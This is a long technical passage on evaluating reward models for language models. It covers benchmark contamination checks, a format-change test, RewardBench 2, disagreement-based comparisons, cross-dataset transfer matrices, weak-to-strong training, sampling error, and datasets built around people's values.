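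The script compares only the prompts, not the responses. It converts the text to lower case, drops punctuation and one-character words, and lists every run of 7 to 13 consecutive words in each prompt. It then counts the runs that each benchmark prompt shares with each training prompt, and flags the training prompt if there is at least one.

The count also helps to separate copied prompts from common phrases. If two prompts share a passage of L words, where L is at least 12 and no run repeats, the number of shared runs is

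(L − 6) + (L − 7) + … + (L − 12) = 7L − 63

A single shared seven-word phrase scores 1, and a shared passage of 20 words scores 77. The strongest match in the Skywork data was a prompt proposing a guessing game about the user's personality. It scored 2,128, the same as a word-for-word copy of 313 words would.

The script found 673 matches among RewardBench's 2,985 items, so up to 23% of the benchmark was affected. The true share may be a little lower, because the script checks each training source separately and counts a prompt twice if it matches two sources. Of the matches, 297 were programming problems and 233 were maths problems. RewardBench poses the same programming problems in six programming languages, and each language had between 44 and 53 matches, so the programming overlap probably involves about 50 distinct problems.

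The script flagged 5,402 training prompts. Skywork removed the ones in Magpie Ultra, a synthetic dataset that supplied about a third of the training pairs. This reduced the 81,973 pairs by 4,957, or 6%.

Lambert had not expected contamination in a Magpie dataset, because its prompts are supposed to be new. Magpie gives a chat model only the marker that opens a user's turn. The model then writes a prompt like one a user might send, and answers it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Instruct generated Magpie Ultra this way. Lambert thinks Meta had probably trained the model on some of RewardBench's prompts, which it then reproduced. It is uncertain how those prompts got into the training data, but they need not have come from RewardBench itself, because some of them originally came from popular training datasets such as Alpaca.

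When Liu and colleagues retrained the models without the overlapping pairs, the smaller model's score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the larger's from 93.8 to 94.3, although removing the overlap should have lowered them. Differences of this size could be due to chance. Memorising the removed pairs would not have revealed RewardBench's answers, because only the prompts overlapped. Llama 3.1 had written the training responses and ArmoRM had labelled them. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences that conflicted with the benchmark's.

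The number of matches shows how much of a test is suspect, but not how much the overlap changed the score. A developer can learn more by scoring the matched and unmatched test items separately. Dropping the matched items from the test takes much less work than retraining the model.

The cleaned dataset still contained 445 flagged prompts from other sources, which matched 460 RewardBench prompts. Skywork had removed 92% of the flagged training prompts, but about two-thirds of the affected benchmark prompts still had matches in the training data. Removing the remaining matches barely changed the scores. Other training datasets also overlapped with RewardBench, including Preference 700K, which matched 800 of its prompts.

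### What word matching misses

A search for identical words cannot find paraphrased or translated prompts. Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, notes that any language model can now do the paraphrasing. Wang adds that shuffling the options in a multiple-choice question, or writing "a." in place of "A)", can also hide a match. Lambert's script would still find the match after the second change, because it ignores case, punctuation and single letters. But it also ignores single digits, so it would wrongly match two sums that differ only in those digits. Even when Skywork checked its second training dataset with a stricter rule, requiring 13 matching words, about 23% of the flagged samples were false positives.

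Word matching also requires access to the training data, including the data used to train the underlying language model, and outsiders rarely have that access. Among the second-generation Skywork models, one built on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, while one trained on the same preference data but built on Qwen3 8B averaged 79.3, even though Qwen3 is about a year newer. Wang suggests that Llama may have been trained on some of the test material, although Llama may also be a better starting point for a reward model.

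### Removing an irrelevant instruction

Wang's main contribution is a test that needs no access to the training data. Skywork released its second series of reward models in July 2025. The strongest, trained on about 40 million pairs, beat the other reward models on all seven benchmarks in the accompanying paper. Wang thought these results were implausibly good. One of the benchmarks was JudgeBench, which *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes as 620 difficult pairs written by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Skywork's model scored 83.4% on it, while *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* puts top reward models at about 64%. Skywork had not released the training data, so nobody outside the company could check it for overlap.

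Wang used 154 multiple-choice knowledge questions from JudgeBench. Each ends with an instruction to repeat the letter of the answer five times in a row, presumably so that a program can find it easily. This instruction doesn't affect which answer is right. Wang deleted it from the prompts, along with the repeated letters from the responses, and scored the pairs again. Each response still gave its answer as a single letter.

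| Skywork reward model | Original accuracy | Without the repeated letters | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 40 million pairs | 80.5% | 66.9% | 13.6 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 26 million pairs | 74.7% | 70.1% | 4.6 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 69.5% | 63.6% | 5.9 |
| First series, v0.2 | 59.7% | 53.9% | 5.8 |
| First series, v0.1 | 58.5% | 53.0% | 5.5 |

All five models lost accuracy, including one from September 2024, the month before JudgeBench came out. A drop of about five points therefore doesn't indicate training on JudgeBench. The repeated letters make the final answer easy to find, which may help any model that reads its score from the end of a response. The 40-million-pair model's drop was eight or nine points larger, which is suspicious. Without the letters, it did worse than the version trained on less data.

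With only 154 questions, each is worth 0.65 points. The flagship model had a net loss of 21 questions, and the others had net losses of seven to nine. The flagship's loss is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between models is less certain. If the edit changed about 30 of each model's verdicts, some for the better and some for the worse, the difference between two models' losses would have a standard error of about eight questions, and the observed gaps of 12 to 14 would be less than two standard errors. Knowing how many verdicts changed in each direction would settle this, but Wang did not report it.

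A larger drop would also show only that the model relies on a format, which it could have learned from other multiple-choice questions without seeing any JudgeBench item. Wang concedes that the design is imperfect and says the model "possibly (but not definitively)" benefited from contamination. Wang is also first author on HelpSteer3, a rival source of training data, and so has an interest in the result. But the models and questions are public, so anyone can repeat the test.

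In the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper, Liu and colleagues report that before training they removed every pair whose prompt shared 13 consecutive words with a prompt from any of the benchmarks. They later searched prompts and responses together for shared runs of 5 to 13 words, and asked a large language model to rule out common phrases. They found no genuine contamination among the new matches. They do not discuss Wang's test in this account.

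However, the instruction about repeating the letter is longer than 13 words, so their filter should have removed any training prompt that contained it word for word. If the filter worked as described, the model must have come to depend on the format in some other way, perhaps through reworded prompts or through its base model, neither of which word matching would detect.

Developers can apply Wang's idea to other targets. They need a change that doesn't affect the correct answer, such as reordering options or renaming the people in a question, and at least one comparison model that cannot have seen the test. Without the older Skywork models for comparison, the five-point drop would also have looked like evidence of contamination.

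### Collecting new prompts: RewardBench 2

The surest way to avoid overlap is to write or collect items that nobody has published. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues obtained unreleased prompts from WildChat, which records people's chatbot conversations with their consent. These prompts make up about 70% of the benchmark. The researchers started with around 3,000 prompts and kept 1,865 after checking them manually and with software.

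The prompts fall into six domains: focus (staying on topic, 495 prompts), factuality (475), safety (450), maths (183), following precise instructions (160) and ties (102), where several answers are equally good. Twenty language models generated most of the responses.

Outside the ties domain, each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones, and the reward model has to give the correct one the highest score. Random guessing gets 25%, compared with 50% on pairs of responses, which leaves a wider range of scores for separating weak models from strong ones. In the ties domain, the model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one without strongly favouring one correct answer over another. For example, "red" and "green" are equally good answers to a request for a colour of the rainbow.

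Reward models scored about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Malik and colleagues changed the format and chose harder tasks, so the whole drop should not be attributed to contamination. A model that ranks 94% of pairs correctly would pick the best of four responses only 83% of the time (0.94³) if its three comparisons were independent. The real loss from the format is probably smaller, because all three comparisons involve the same correct response. To compare RewardBench 2 with a pairwise dataset, a developer can split each item into three pairs and report pairwise accuracy.

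Malik and colleagues also compared their prompts with twenty widely used language model evaluations and made sure that none overlapped. They wanted to find out whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well a reward model works in best-of-n sampling and PPO, and shared prompts alone could have produced a correlation. The comparison did not cover the datasets people use to train reward models. Keeping the prompts unpublished protected against overlap with those datasets, but only until the benchmark came out in June 2025.

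Labels may not be independent even when the prompts are new. In the factuality domain, a response is labeled accurate or inaccurate when two language models agree, and people check only a sample. GPT-4o helped grade the safety responses, though people then checked every item. A reward model trained on labels from the same language models could have an advantage in these domains.

### Judging only the disagreements

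Another approach is to generate new responses and collect judgements only where they will be most informative. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) does this by looking for the pairs on which two reward models disagree most.

They took prompts from six public benchmarks and had a language model rewrite them into more complex versions, to make it less likely that the reward models had seen them. For each of 1,000 prompts, five language models drawn from a pool of 20 wrote responses. Ten reward models scored all the responses, and Luo and colleagues rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For two reward models A and B and two responses to the same prompt, the discrepancy is

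| [A(response 1) − A(response 2)] − [B(response 1) − B(response 2)] |

If reward model A scores two responses 0.9 and 0.3 while model B scores them 0.4 and 0.7, the discrepancy is |0.6 − (−0.3)| = 0.9. Ten reward models can be paired in 45 ways, and Luo and colleagues kept the ten response pairs with the largest discrepancy for each pairing. That left 450 response pairs to judge instead of all 10,000.

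Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, and it agreed with the majority of three human researchers on 94.5% of 200 sampled pairs. A reward model won a comparison if it agreed with the judge and its opponent did not, and a Bradley–Terry model ranked the reward models by these wins. The ranking was stable over five runs with new prompts and responses, but rankings from the same number of randomly chosen pairs were not.

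The results look very different from those on RewardBench 2. The table shows eight of the ten models, ordered by RewardBench 2 score.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 score | Rank among ten in the competition | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 10 | 24.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 7 | 37.6% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | 2 | 74.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 75.8 | 1 | 91.6% |
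| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7 | 9 | 26.0% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 73.9 | 4 | 49.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1 | 6 | 44.1% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 66.5 | 5 | 48.3% |

The model that ranked first on RewardBench 2 ranked last on the other test. Across these eight models, the rank correlation between the two tests is about −0.3, which is indistinguishable from no relationship with so few models.

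In each pair, two reward models disagree, so when one is right the other is normally wrong, and the average agreement rate across all ten models is 50%. An agreement rate of 24.9% therefore measures a model's performance relative to the particular models it was compared with. It does not mean that the model is usually wrong, and it cannot be used as a measure of transfer accuracy.

Luo and colleagues see the result as a sign that fixed benchmarks overstate how well the Skywork model generalises. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which presents a method for generating preference data, offers some support for this. The Skywork model beat the paper's chosen judge on RewardBench 2, but in early experiments, using the Skywork model's scores as labels made the resulting language models significantly worse.

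The judge's own preferences could also explain part of the new ranking. In one published example, the question is what happens if a lemming jumps off a cliff. Both responses debunk the myth of lemming suicide. The Skywork model preferred the shorter one, while Claude preferred the more comprehensive one. Luo and colleagues call this a length bias in the reward model, but many readers would be happy with the shorter answer.

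Results on RM-Bench, a benchmark that separates content from style, are consistent with this. On its hardest items, where the wrong response has the more attractive style, the last-placed Skywork model scored 86.5%, while an updated version of the first-placed model scored 42.1%. A model that scores responses too highly for their style could do well in a competition whose judge favors detailed answers.

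The rescaling is also a problem because it uses each model's highest and lowest scores, so one extreme score squeezes all of that model's other scores together. The largest discrepancies will then mostly reflect where the other model's scores are very high or very low. Converting scores to ranks before comparing them would show how much this matters.

The selection rule is still useful to a developer who can pay for only a few hundred human judgements. They can take prompts from the intended product, generate responses with the current policy, and have people judge the pairs on which two candidate reward models differ most. The same people could also judge a random sample of pairs to measure ordinary accuracy, which the competition cannot measure.

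## Training on one dataset and scoring on others

To run a transfer test on several independent datasets, a developer trains one reward model on each dataset and scores every model on every dataset's test split. The results form a train–test matrix, with a row for each training dataset and a column for each test dataset. The diagonal holds the ordinary held-out accuracies, and the other cells hold the transfer accuracies.

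### Running the test

1. Choose one base model and one training recipe, and use them for every dataset.
2. Train a reward model on each dataset's training split, and repeat with different random seeds.
3. Make every decision about training, such as the learning rate and when to stop, without looking at the target datasets.
4. Score every model on every test split, and save its verdict on each pair as well as its overall accuracy.

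Developers can easily use target data by accident. If they save several checkpoints during training and keep the one that scores best on the target dataset, they have used its labels to choose the model, and the resulting score is too high.

Le and colleagues trained every model with the same settings. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, made three passes through the data, and kept the final checkpoint. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, instead tuned the settings separately for each training dataset, using validation data from that dataset only. Both approaches keep the target dataset out of training. Fixed settings are simpler, but they may suit some datasets better than others.

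Dataset size also complicates the comparison, because Le and colleagues' training sets range from 7,862 to 115,396 pairs and a model may transfer better only because it saw more data. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) avoids this problem by training on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. Equal sizes make it easier to tell which kind of data transfers best, but a comparison at full size is more useful for deciding which of the available datasets to train on.

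Even a developer who cares about only one reward model, and so only one row of the matrix, needs to train a model on each target's own data to know what score to expect on that target. That takes as many training runs as the full matrix, and scoring the extra models takes little compute by comparison.

### The results for Llama-3.1-8B

Le and colleagues used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They ran everything on two model families, Llama and Qwen, with three seeds each. They mainly studied training on labels from a weaker model, but for comparison they also trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on the datasets' own labels, known as gold labels. The tables below show the pairwise accuracy of the Llama-3.1-8B models trained on gold labels, averaged over the three seeds. Held-out accuracies are in bold.

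| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | **79.34** | 60.98 | 73.50 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.76 | **72.64** | 71.47 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.26 | 64.67 | **77.31** |

| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic Harmless | Tested on PKU-SafeRLHF | Tested on RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | **72.54** | 92.64 | 90.24 |
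| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.88 | **89.28** | 81.19 |
| RAIL | 70.23 | 96.48 | **91.06** |

Scores are directly comparable within a column, because the models judged the same pairs, but not across a row, because some test sets are harder or have less consistent labels than others.

On each helpfulness dataset, the model trained on that dataset did best, by 3.8 to 11.7 points. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports a similar matrix for HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and Skywork's preference data, in which the model trained on a given dataset also usually did best on it.

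### Separating a harder target from poor transfer

The model trained on HelpSteer3 scores 79.34% on its own held-out split and 60.98% on Anthropic Helpful, a fall of 18.36 points. But a model trained on Anthropic Helpful itself reaches only 72.64% there. This is the target ceiling, and it splits the fall into two parts:

79.34 − 60.98 = (79.34 − 72.64) + (72.64 − 60.98)

18.36 = 6.70 + 11.66

The 6.70 points reflect a harder target, on which even a model trained on matching data does worse. This difficulty includes noisier labels. The remaining 11.66 points are the transfer gap. The result is similar for the Qwen3-8B models, which fall 20.83 points, 7.92 from the harder target and 12.91 from the transfer gap.

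Calderon and colleagues proposed this split for language tasks in general. They measured more than 14,000 shifts between domains, such as from book reviews to airline reviews, and found that a large fall often came from moving to a harder domain. In most of their tasks, the fall also varied more across shifts than the gap did.

The table shows both measures for every pair of datasets in the Llama results, in both directions.

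| Datasets A and B | Fall, A to B | Fall, B to A | Gap, A to B | Gap, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, Anthropic Helpful | 18.36 | 4.88 | 11.66 | 11.58 |
| HelpSteer3, UltraFeedback | 5.84 | 6.05 | 3.81 | 8.08 |
| Anthropic Helpful, UltraFeedback | 1.17 | 12.64 | 5.84 | 7.97 |
| Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF | −20.10 | 24.40 | −3.36 | 7.66 |
| Anthropic Harmless, RAIL | −17.70 | 20.83 | 0.82 | 2.31 |
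| PKU-SafeRLHF, RAIL | 8.09 | −5.42 | 9.87 | −7.20 |

When tested on each other's datasets, the HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful models trailed the model trained on that dataset by almost the same margin. The HelpSteer3 model's score fell 18 points from its score on its own dataset, while the Anthropic Helpful model's fell only 5, because the Anthropic Helpful model was moving to an easier test, which offset most of its loss.

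A developer could also make the opposite mistake and discard the RAIL model because its score dropped from 91% to 70%, even though it came within 2.31 points of the model trained on Anthropic Harmless.

### Does held-out accuracy predict transfer?

In the Llama matrices, a model's held-out accuracy barely predicts its scores on other datasets. The 12 transfer scores have a correlation of 0.03 with the model's own held-out accuracy and about 0.9 with the target ceiling. Calderon and colleagues also found that performance on a new domain correlated much more closely with the difficulty of that domain than with performance on the old one.

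This comparison puts held-out accuracy at a slight disadvantage because datasets differ widely in label consistency. A better check compares the two models trained on other datasets, one target at a time. The model with the higher held-out accuracy did better on four of the six targets with Llama and three of the six with Qwen. Seven out of 12 is about what chance would give, although 12 comparisons are too few to rule out a modest relationship.

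Developers more often choose between models trained on the same data, and held-out accuracy can mislead them there too. *HAF-RM* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) trained models on five datasets and tested each one on the other datasets in the same category, chat or safety. It compared standard reward models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on preference pairs. The probabilities the trained model assigns to responses can then serve as reward scores.

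With Mistral-7B-Instruct as the base model, DPO averaged 75.9% accuracy on held-out data, against 73.2% for the other method, but 61.2% against 68.0% on the other datasets in the category. The order also reversed with the base version of Mistral. With Phi-2, a smaller model, the two methods were within a point of each other on held-out data and 12 points apart on the other datasets. The experiment used only one seed, but differences this large and consistent are unlikely to be due to chance.

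### When the model trained on the target loses

The results for PKU-SafeRLHF don't fit this account. On its test split, a model trained on the same dataset scores 89.28%, while models trained on Anthropic Harmless and RAIL score 92.64% and 96.48%. The transfer gaps are therefore negative, at −3.36 and −7.20 percentage points.

The same thing happened with Qwen, with scores of 88.05%, 93.21% and 95.34%. Even a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on half of RAIL's training pairs (fewer than 4,000) reached 93.62% on PKU-SafeRLHF, over four points higher than a model eight times its size trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself.

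A target ceiling therefore measures only how well one kind of model did with one recipe on one training set, and other models can score higher. If the ceiling is too low, every transfer gap measured against it is too small.

Le and colleagues do not explain this result, and any explanation is conjecture. Dataset size cannot fully explain it, because RAIL has less than a third as many training pairs as PKU-SafeRLHF. Shortcuts are also unlikely to explain it, because a pattern found only in PKU-SafeRLHF should have helped the model trained on it.

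Three passes may have been too many for this dataset, causing the model to fit errors in the training labels. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, held-out accuracy was highest after a single pass and fell with further training. Le and colleagues' own results offer some support for this explanation. When they replaced the gold labels with a small model's predictions, the large model's accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF was 90.83%, higher than with gold labels, even though the small model scored only 85.92%. The small model's predictions may have corrected some of the errors in the gold labels.

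One of the datasets in *HAF-RM*, Beaver Safe, comes from BeaverTails, a sibling project of PKU-SafeRLHF. The researchers trained for roughly one pass through Beaver Safe and used validation data to choose a checkpoint. With all three base models, the standard reward model trained on Beaver Safe beat the one trained on Anthropic Harmless, by 0.6 to 6.5 points. This fits the idea that overtraining lowered the highest score reached on PKU-SafeRLHF, but *HAF-RM* used different datasets and models, and its Beaver Safe data had nearly four times as many training pairs as its Anthropic Harmless data.

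The PKU-SafeRLHF test pairs may also be unusually clear-cut. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) collected separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, so annotators did not have to trade one off against the other. Clear-cut pairs could explain why models trained on other datasets score above 90%, but not why they beat the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF.

Overlap between RAIL and PKU-SafeRLHF is harder to rule out. Le and colleagues say they removed tied pairs but don't mention searching for shared prompts, and the paper they cite for RAIL, *RAIL in the Wild* (Verma, Prasun and colleagues, 2025), describes no preference pairs. But overlap with RAIL would not explain why the Anthropic Harmless model also did better.

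A developer who finds a negative gap should first check the ceiling by measuring the model's validation accuracy after each pass through the training data. If accuracy peaks early, they can retrain with fewer passes. If other models still do better, training on the source and target data together may give a more realistic ceiling.

PKU-SafeRLHF was also a poor dataset to learn from. The model trained on it came last of the three on every harmlessness test, in both model families. By contrast, the model trained on Anthropic Harmless scored over 90% on both of the other datasets, even though its held-out accuracy of 72.54% was the lowest in the category.

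Noisy labels could produce this pattern. They limit the score that any model can reach on the dataset's own test split, but random errors tend to cancel out, so a model trained on tens of thousands of these labels could still learn the right preferences and score well on a cleaner dataset. Close comparisons may also teach a model distinctions that work on obvious cases, while obvious cases teach it little about close ones. The matrix alone cannot show which explanation is right, but it does show that a reward model with a low held-out score can transfer well.

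### Training on a weaker model's labels

In their main experiment, Le and colleagues studied weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model (the student) learns from labels produced by a weaker one (the teacher). Researchers study this as a small-scale version of a problem they expect with more capable AI systems, which people may have to supervise without being able to check all their work.

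The teacher, a model with 1 to 2 billion parameters, learned from the gold labels on one half of each training set. For every pair in the other half, it then estimated the probability that each response was the better one, and an 8-billion-parameter student learned to match those probabilities. Neither model saw any data from the target datasets.

A student that copied its teacher perfectly could never outperform it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) describes earlier theoretical work that makes this precise by linking the student's improvement to how much it disagrees with the teacher's labels. The hope is that the student already knows enough to ignore some of the teacher's mistakes.

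Le and colleagues use three measures to compare the student with the teacher:

raw gain = student's accuracy on the source − teacher's accuracy on the source

absolute out-of-distribution gain = student's accuracy on the target − teacher's accuracy on the target

net transfer score = absolute out-of-distribution gain − any accuracy the student lost on the source, relative to the teacher

The table gives an example from the Llama models, with HelpSteer3 as the source and Anthropic Helpful as the target. The "plain" student learned directly from the teacher's labels. In SEAM, an alternative method, the strong model writes reasons based on a set of principles, and the weak model then chooses the label.

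| Model | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Raw gain | Absolute out-of-distribution gain | Net transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.03 | 52.96 | – | – | – |
| Plain student | 75.74 | 54.42 | 1.71 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| SEAM student | 58.36 | 62.91 | −15.67 | 9.95 | −5.72 |

For the SEAM student, the raw gain is 58.36 − 74.03 = −15.67, and the absolute out-of-distribution gain is 62.91 − 52.96 = 9.95. Its net transfer score is its gain on the target minus its loss on the source, or 9.95 − 15.67 = −5.72. The plain student lost nothing on the source, so its net transfer score equals its absolute out-of-distribution gain.

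The net transfer score gives equal weight to a point lost on the source dataset and a point gained on the target. That makes sense if the reward model has to work on both kinds of data. But a developer whose users resemble Anthropic Helpful's annotators would prefer the SEAM student, which scored higher on that dataset than even the strong model trained on HelpSteer3's gold labels (60.98%).

All three measures are also relative to the teacher, so they should always appear next to the accuracies. The plain student scores above zero on all three but beats guessing by only 4.42 points on Anthropic Helpful.

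Researchers in this area often report recovery instead, which is the student's raw gain divided by the difference between the teacher's score and the score of the strong model trained on gold labels. This can produce absurd numbers when the difference is small. For Qwen on PKU-SafeRLHF, the difference was 0.08 points, so a raw gain of 0.82 points gave a recovery of over 1,000%.

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that plain weak-to-strong training often left the student worse than its teachers when the data changed. But Le and colleagues' plain students beat their teachers by an average of 1.2 points on the source and 2.4 points on the targets, across both families and all the datasets. Only one of the 24 target scores was below the teacher's, by 0.04 points. The students' advantage therefore carried over to new datasets,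 where they did badly mainly in comparison with models trained on the target.

### How much of the gap comes from weak labels

A weak-to-strong student can fall short of the target ceiling because its labels came from a weak teacher, or because its training data came from a different dataset. A strong model trained on the source's gold labels separates the two:

ceiling − student = (ceiling − gold-label source model) + (gold-label source model − student)

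For the plain student trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful, this gives

72.64 − 54.42 = (72.64 − 60.98) + (60.98 − 54.42)

18.22 = 11.66 + 6.56

Better labels for the same HelpSteer3 pairs would therefore have closed about a third of the gap. Averaged over all 24 combinations of source, target and model family, the gap for plain students is 6.37 points, of which 5.22 remain with gold labels and 1.15 come from the weak labels. Le and colleagues' training method keeps the student's internal representations close to the original model's. It reduced the weak-label part to 0.23 points, but the 5.22 points are the same for every training method.

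The figure of 1.15 may be too high, because the paper does not report how many pairs the gold-label models trained on. If they trained on the whole training set, they had twice as much data as the students, and some of their advantage would come from the extra data.

The gap averages 5.22 points overall, but it also differs widely between the categories, at 8.4 points on the helpfulness datasets and 2.0 on the harmlessness datasets. The harmlessness average depends on the negative gaps on PKU-SafeRLHF, and rises to 5.9 without that target. The lower average is therefore not enough to show that judgements about harm transfer better.

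### How much of a difference could be chance

Every accuracy is an estimate from a limited number of test pairs. If a model has accuracy p on n independent pairs, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

HelpSteer3 has 915 test pairs, so the standard error for the model that scored 79.34% is √(0.7934 × 0.2066 / 915), or about 1.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval is roughly two standard errors either way, from about 76.7% to 82.0%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many pairs. If several pairs share a prompt, they are not independent and the true standard error is larger.

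The formula for a single score is a poor guide to the difference between two models tested on the same pairs. Both models will get many of the easy pairs right and many of the mislabelled ones wrong, and those pairs say nothing about which model is better. Only the pairs on which one is right and the other wrong matter. If model A alone is right on b pairs and model B alone is right on c pairs, then

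difference in accuracy = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

On HelpSteer3, the Llama model trained on UltraFeedback beat the one trained on Anthropic Helpful by 3.5 points, or 32 pairs. If the two scores are treated as independent, the difference has a standard error of 2.15 points, so the lead is only 1.6 standard errors and could easily be chance. A pair-by-pair comparison can give a smaller standard error, but it requires knowing how often the models disagreed, which the published accuracies do not show. As an invented example, if the UltraFeedback model alone was right on 108 pairs and the Anthropic Helpful model alone was right on 76, the standard error would be 1.5 points. The same lead would then be 2.4 standard errors, which is fairly good evidence. Developers should therefore save each model's result on every pair.

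The transfer gap is also a difference between two models on the same test pairs, so it benefits from this method. The drop from held-out accuracy to transfer accuracy does not benefit from it, because that drop is measured across two different test sets.

Surprisingly, the RAIL model got about 88 more of the 1,222 PKU-SafeRLHF test pairs right than the model trained on that dataset, a lead of 7.2 points. Even without the individual verdicts, this lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The standard error of the difference is largest if the two models never made the same mistake, and in that case it is 1.1 points, less than a sixth of the lead.

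The random seed is another source of error. It changes such things as the order of the examples and the starting values of the new weights, so two training runs on the same data give slightly different reward models. For the Llama models trained on gold labels, Le and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.26 to 0.77 points across three seeds. With a single run of each model, a one-point difference between two models could easily come from the seeds. Averaging three runs of each cuts this error by a factor of about 1.7.

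These standard deviations understate the total uncertainty, because all the runs used the same test pairs. For the HelpSteer3 model's held-out score, the standard deviation across seeds is 0.37 points, while the sampling error is 1.3. The reported standard deviations may also be unreliable. In 14 of the 36 gold-label results for the two families, the standard deviation is exactly 0.72 or 0.77, and none of the 36 is above 0.77. The paper doesn't explain this.

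Which training dataset gives the better score can depend on the base model. On UltraFeedback, the Llama model scored two points higher when trained on HelpSteer3 than when trained on Anthropic Helpful, but the Qwen model scored more than three points lower. Running more seeds with a single base model cannot reveal such a difference, so a developer should repeat the test with the base model they plan to use.

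Adding test pairs or seeds also doesn't make up for having few datasets. The average gap of 5.22 points comes from 24 transfer scores but only six datasets, and leaving out PKU-SafeRLHF as a target raises it to 7.4. That change is larger than the sampling error of any single score in the matrices, so a developer will often learn more from adding another independent dataset than from adding test pairs to existing ones.

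## Testing on datasets about people's values

A general preference dataset usually gives each pair of responses one label. If a reward model scores 61% on it, a developer cannot tell whether the model disagrees with everyone some of the time or with a few people almost all of the time. A values-grounded dataset also records who made each choice, or which value each response expresses, so the developer can find out whose preferences the model's scores match.

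*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If a pair of such replies were in HH-RLHF, it would carry one annotator's choice, and the public data would not show which of about 115 annotators had made it. A reward model that ranked the secular reply higher would be scored as right or wrong based on that one choice.

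### How researchers built PRISM, Community Alignment and RAIL

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries. In a survey, participants gave details of their background, described their values in their own words, and rated how much various qualities in a chatbot mattered to them. Most wanted factual answers, but they were divided on whether a chatbot should reflect their values (average rating 54 out of 100, standard deviation 26).

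Each participant then aimed to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something that represented their values, and two about something people in their community would disagree on. Up to four of the 21 language models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-rated model continued the conversation, offering two responses at each turn. Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave no guidelines on what makes a response good, so each person applied their own standard.

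PRISM links each of its 68,371 ratings to the survey answers of the person who gave it. Researchers can therefore see whose preferences a reward model agrees with, but not which values were behind those preferences. For example, a participant might give a low rating to an answer about abortion because of the position it takes, or because the model refused to take one. Refusals lowered ratings, but a regression on refusals, length and formatting explained only 6% of the variation in ratings.

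PRISM's responses may also be too alike to reveal some differences in values. Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between responses written to express contrasting values. The contrasts followed two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from "survival" (economic and physical security) to "self-expression" (personal autonomy). People's choices varied widely within each country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their responses were on the secular and self-expressive side.

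When a model generated four responses to a prompt separately, on average only 15% of the sets included a response with traditional values. Asking a single model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

Zhang and colleagues then had an AI judge relabel PRISM's pairs according to which response better expressed a chosen value, and fine-tuned language models on the labels. Models trained on PRISM's original responses hardly moved towards the chosen value, but those trained on the more diverse responses beat their original versions in about 70–90% of comparisons. The lack of diversity in PRISM's responses presumably affects testing as well as training. A reward model could be strongly biased against religious answers, and PRISM would contain few pairs that exposed the bias.

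Zhang and colleagues built Community Alignment to fix this. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are not in English. Annotators chose the best of four responses. For the opening prompt, a model wrote three responses together to represent diverse values, and the fourth was an ordinary response from Llama. Annotators explained 44% of their choices.

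Community Alignment's most useful feature for testing is that at least ten people judged the same responses to each of 2,582 prompts. PRISM and HH-RLHF have only one judge per prompt, so they provide no direct measure of how people disagree about a pair of responses. Of the three datasets, Community Alignment best fits the description "values-grounded", although it does not label which value each response expresses.

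RAIL has a much weaker claim to be about people's values, because it uses values that a chatbot expressed, and nobody asked the chatbot's users about theirs. Verma and colleagues started from Anthropic's "Values in the Wild" data, in which Claude had identified 3,307 values expressed by the assistant in 308,210 conversations. They assigned each value to one or more of eight dimensions (fairness, safety, reliability, transparency, privacy, accountability, inclusivity and user impact) and added up how often the values in each dimension appeared.

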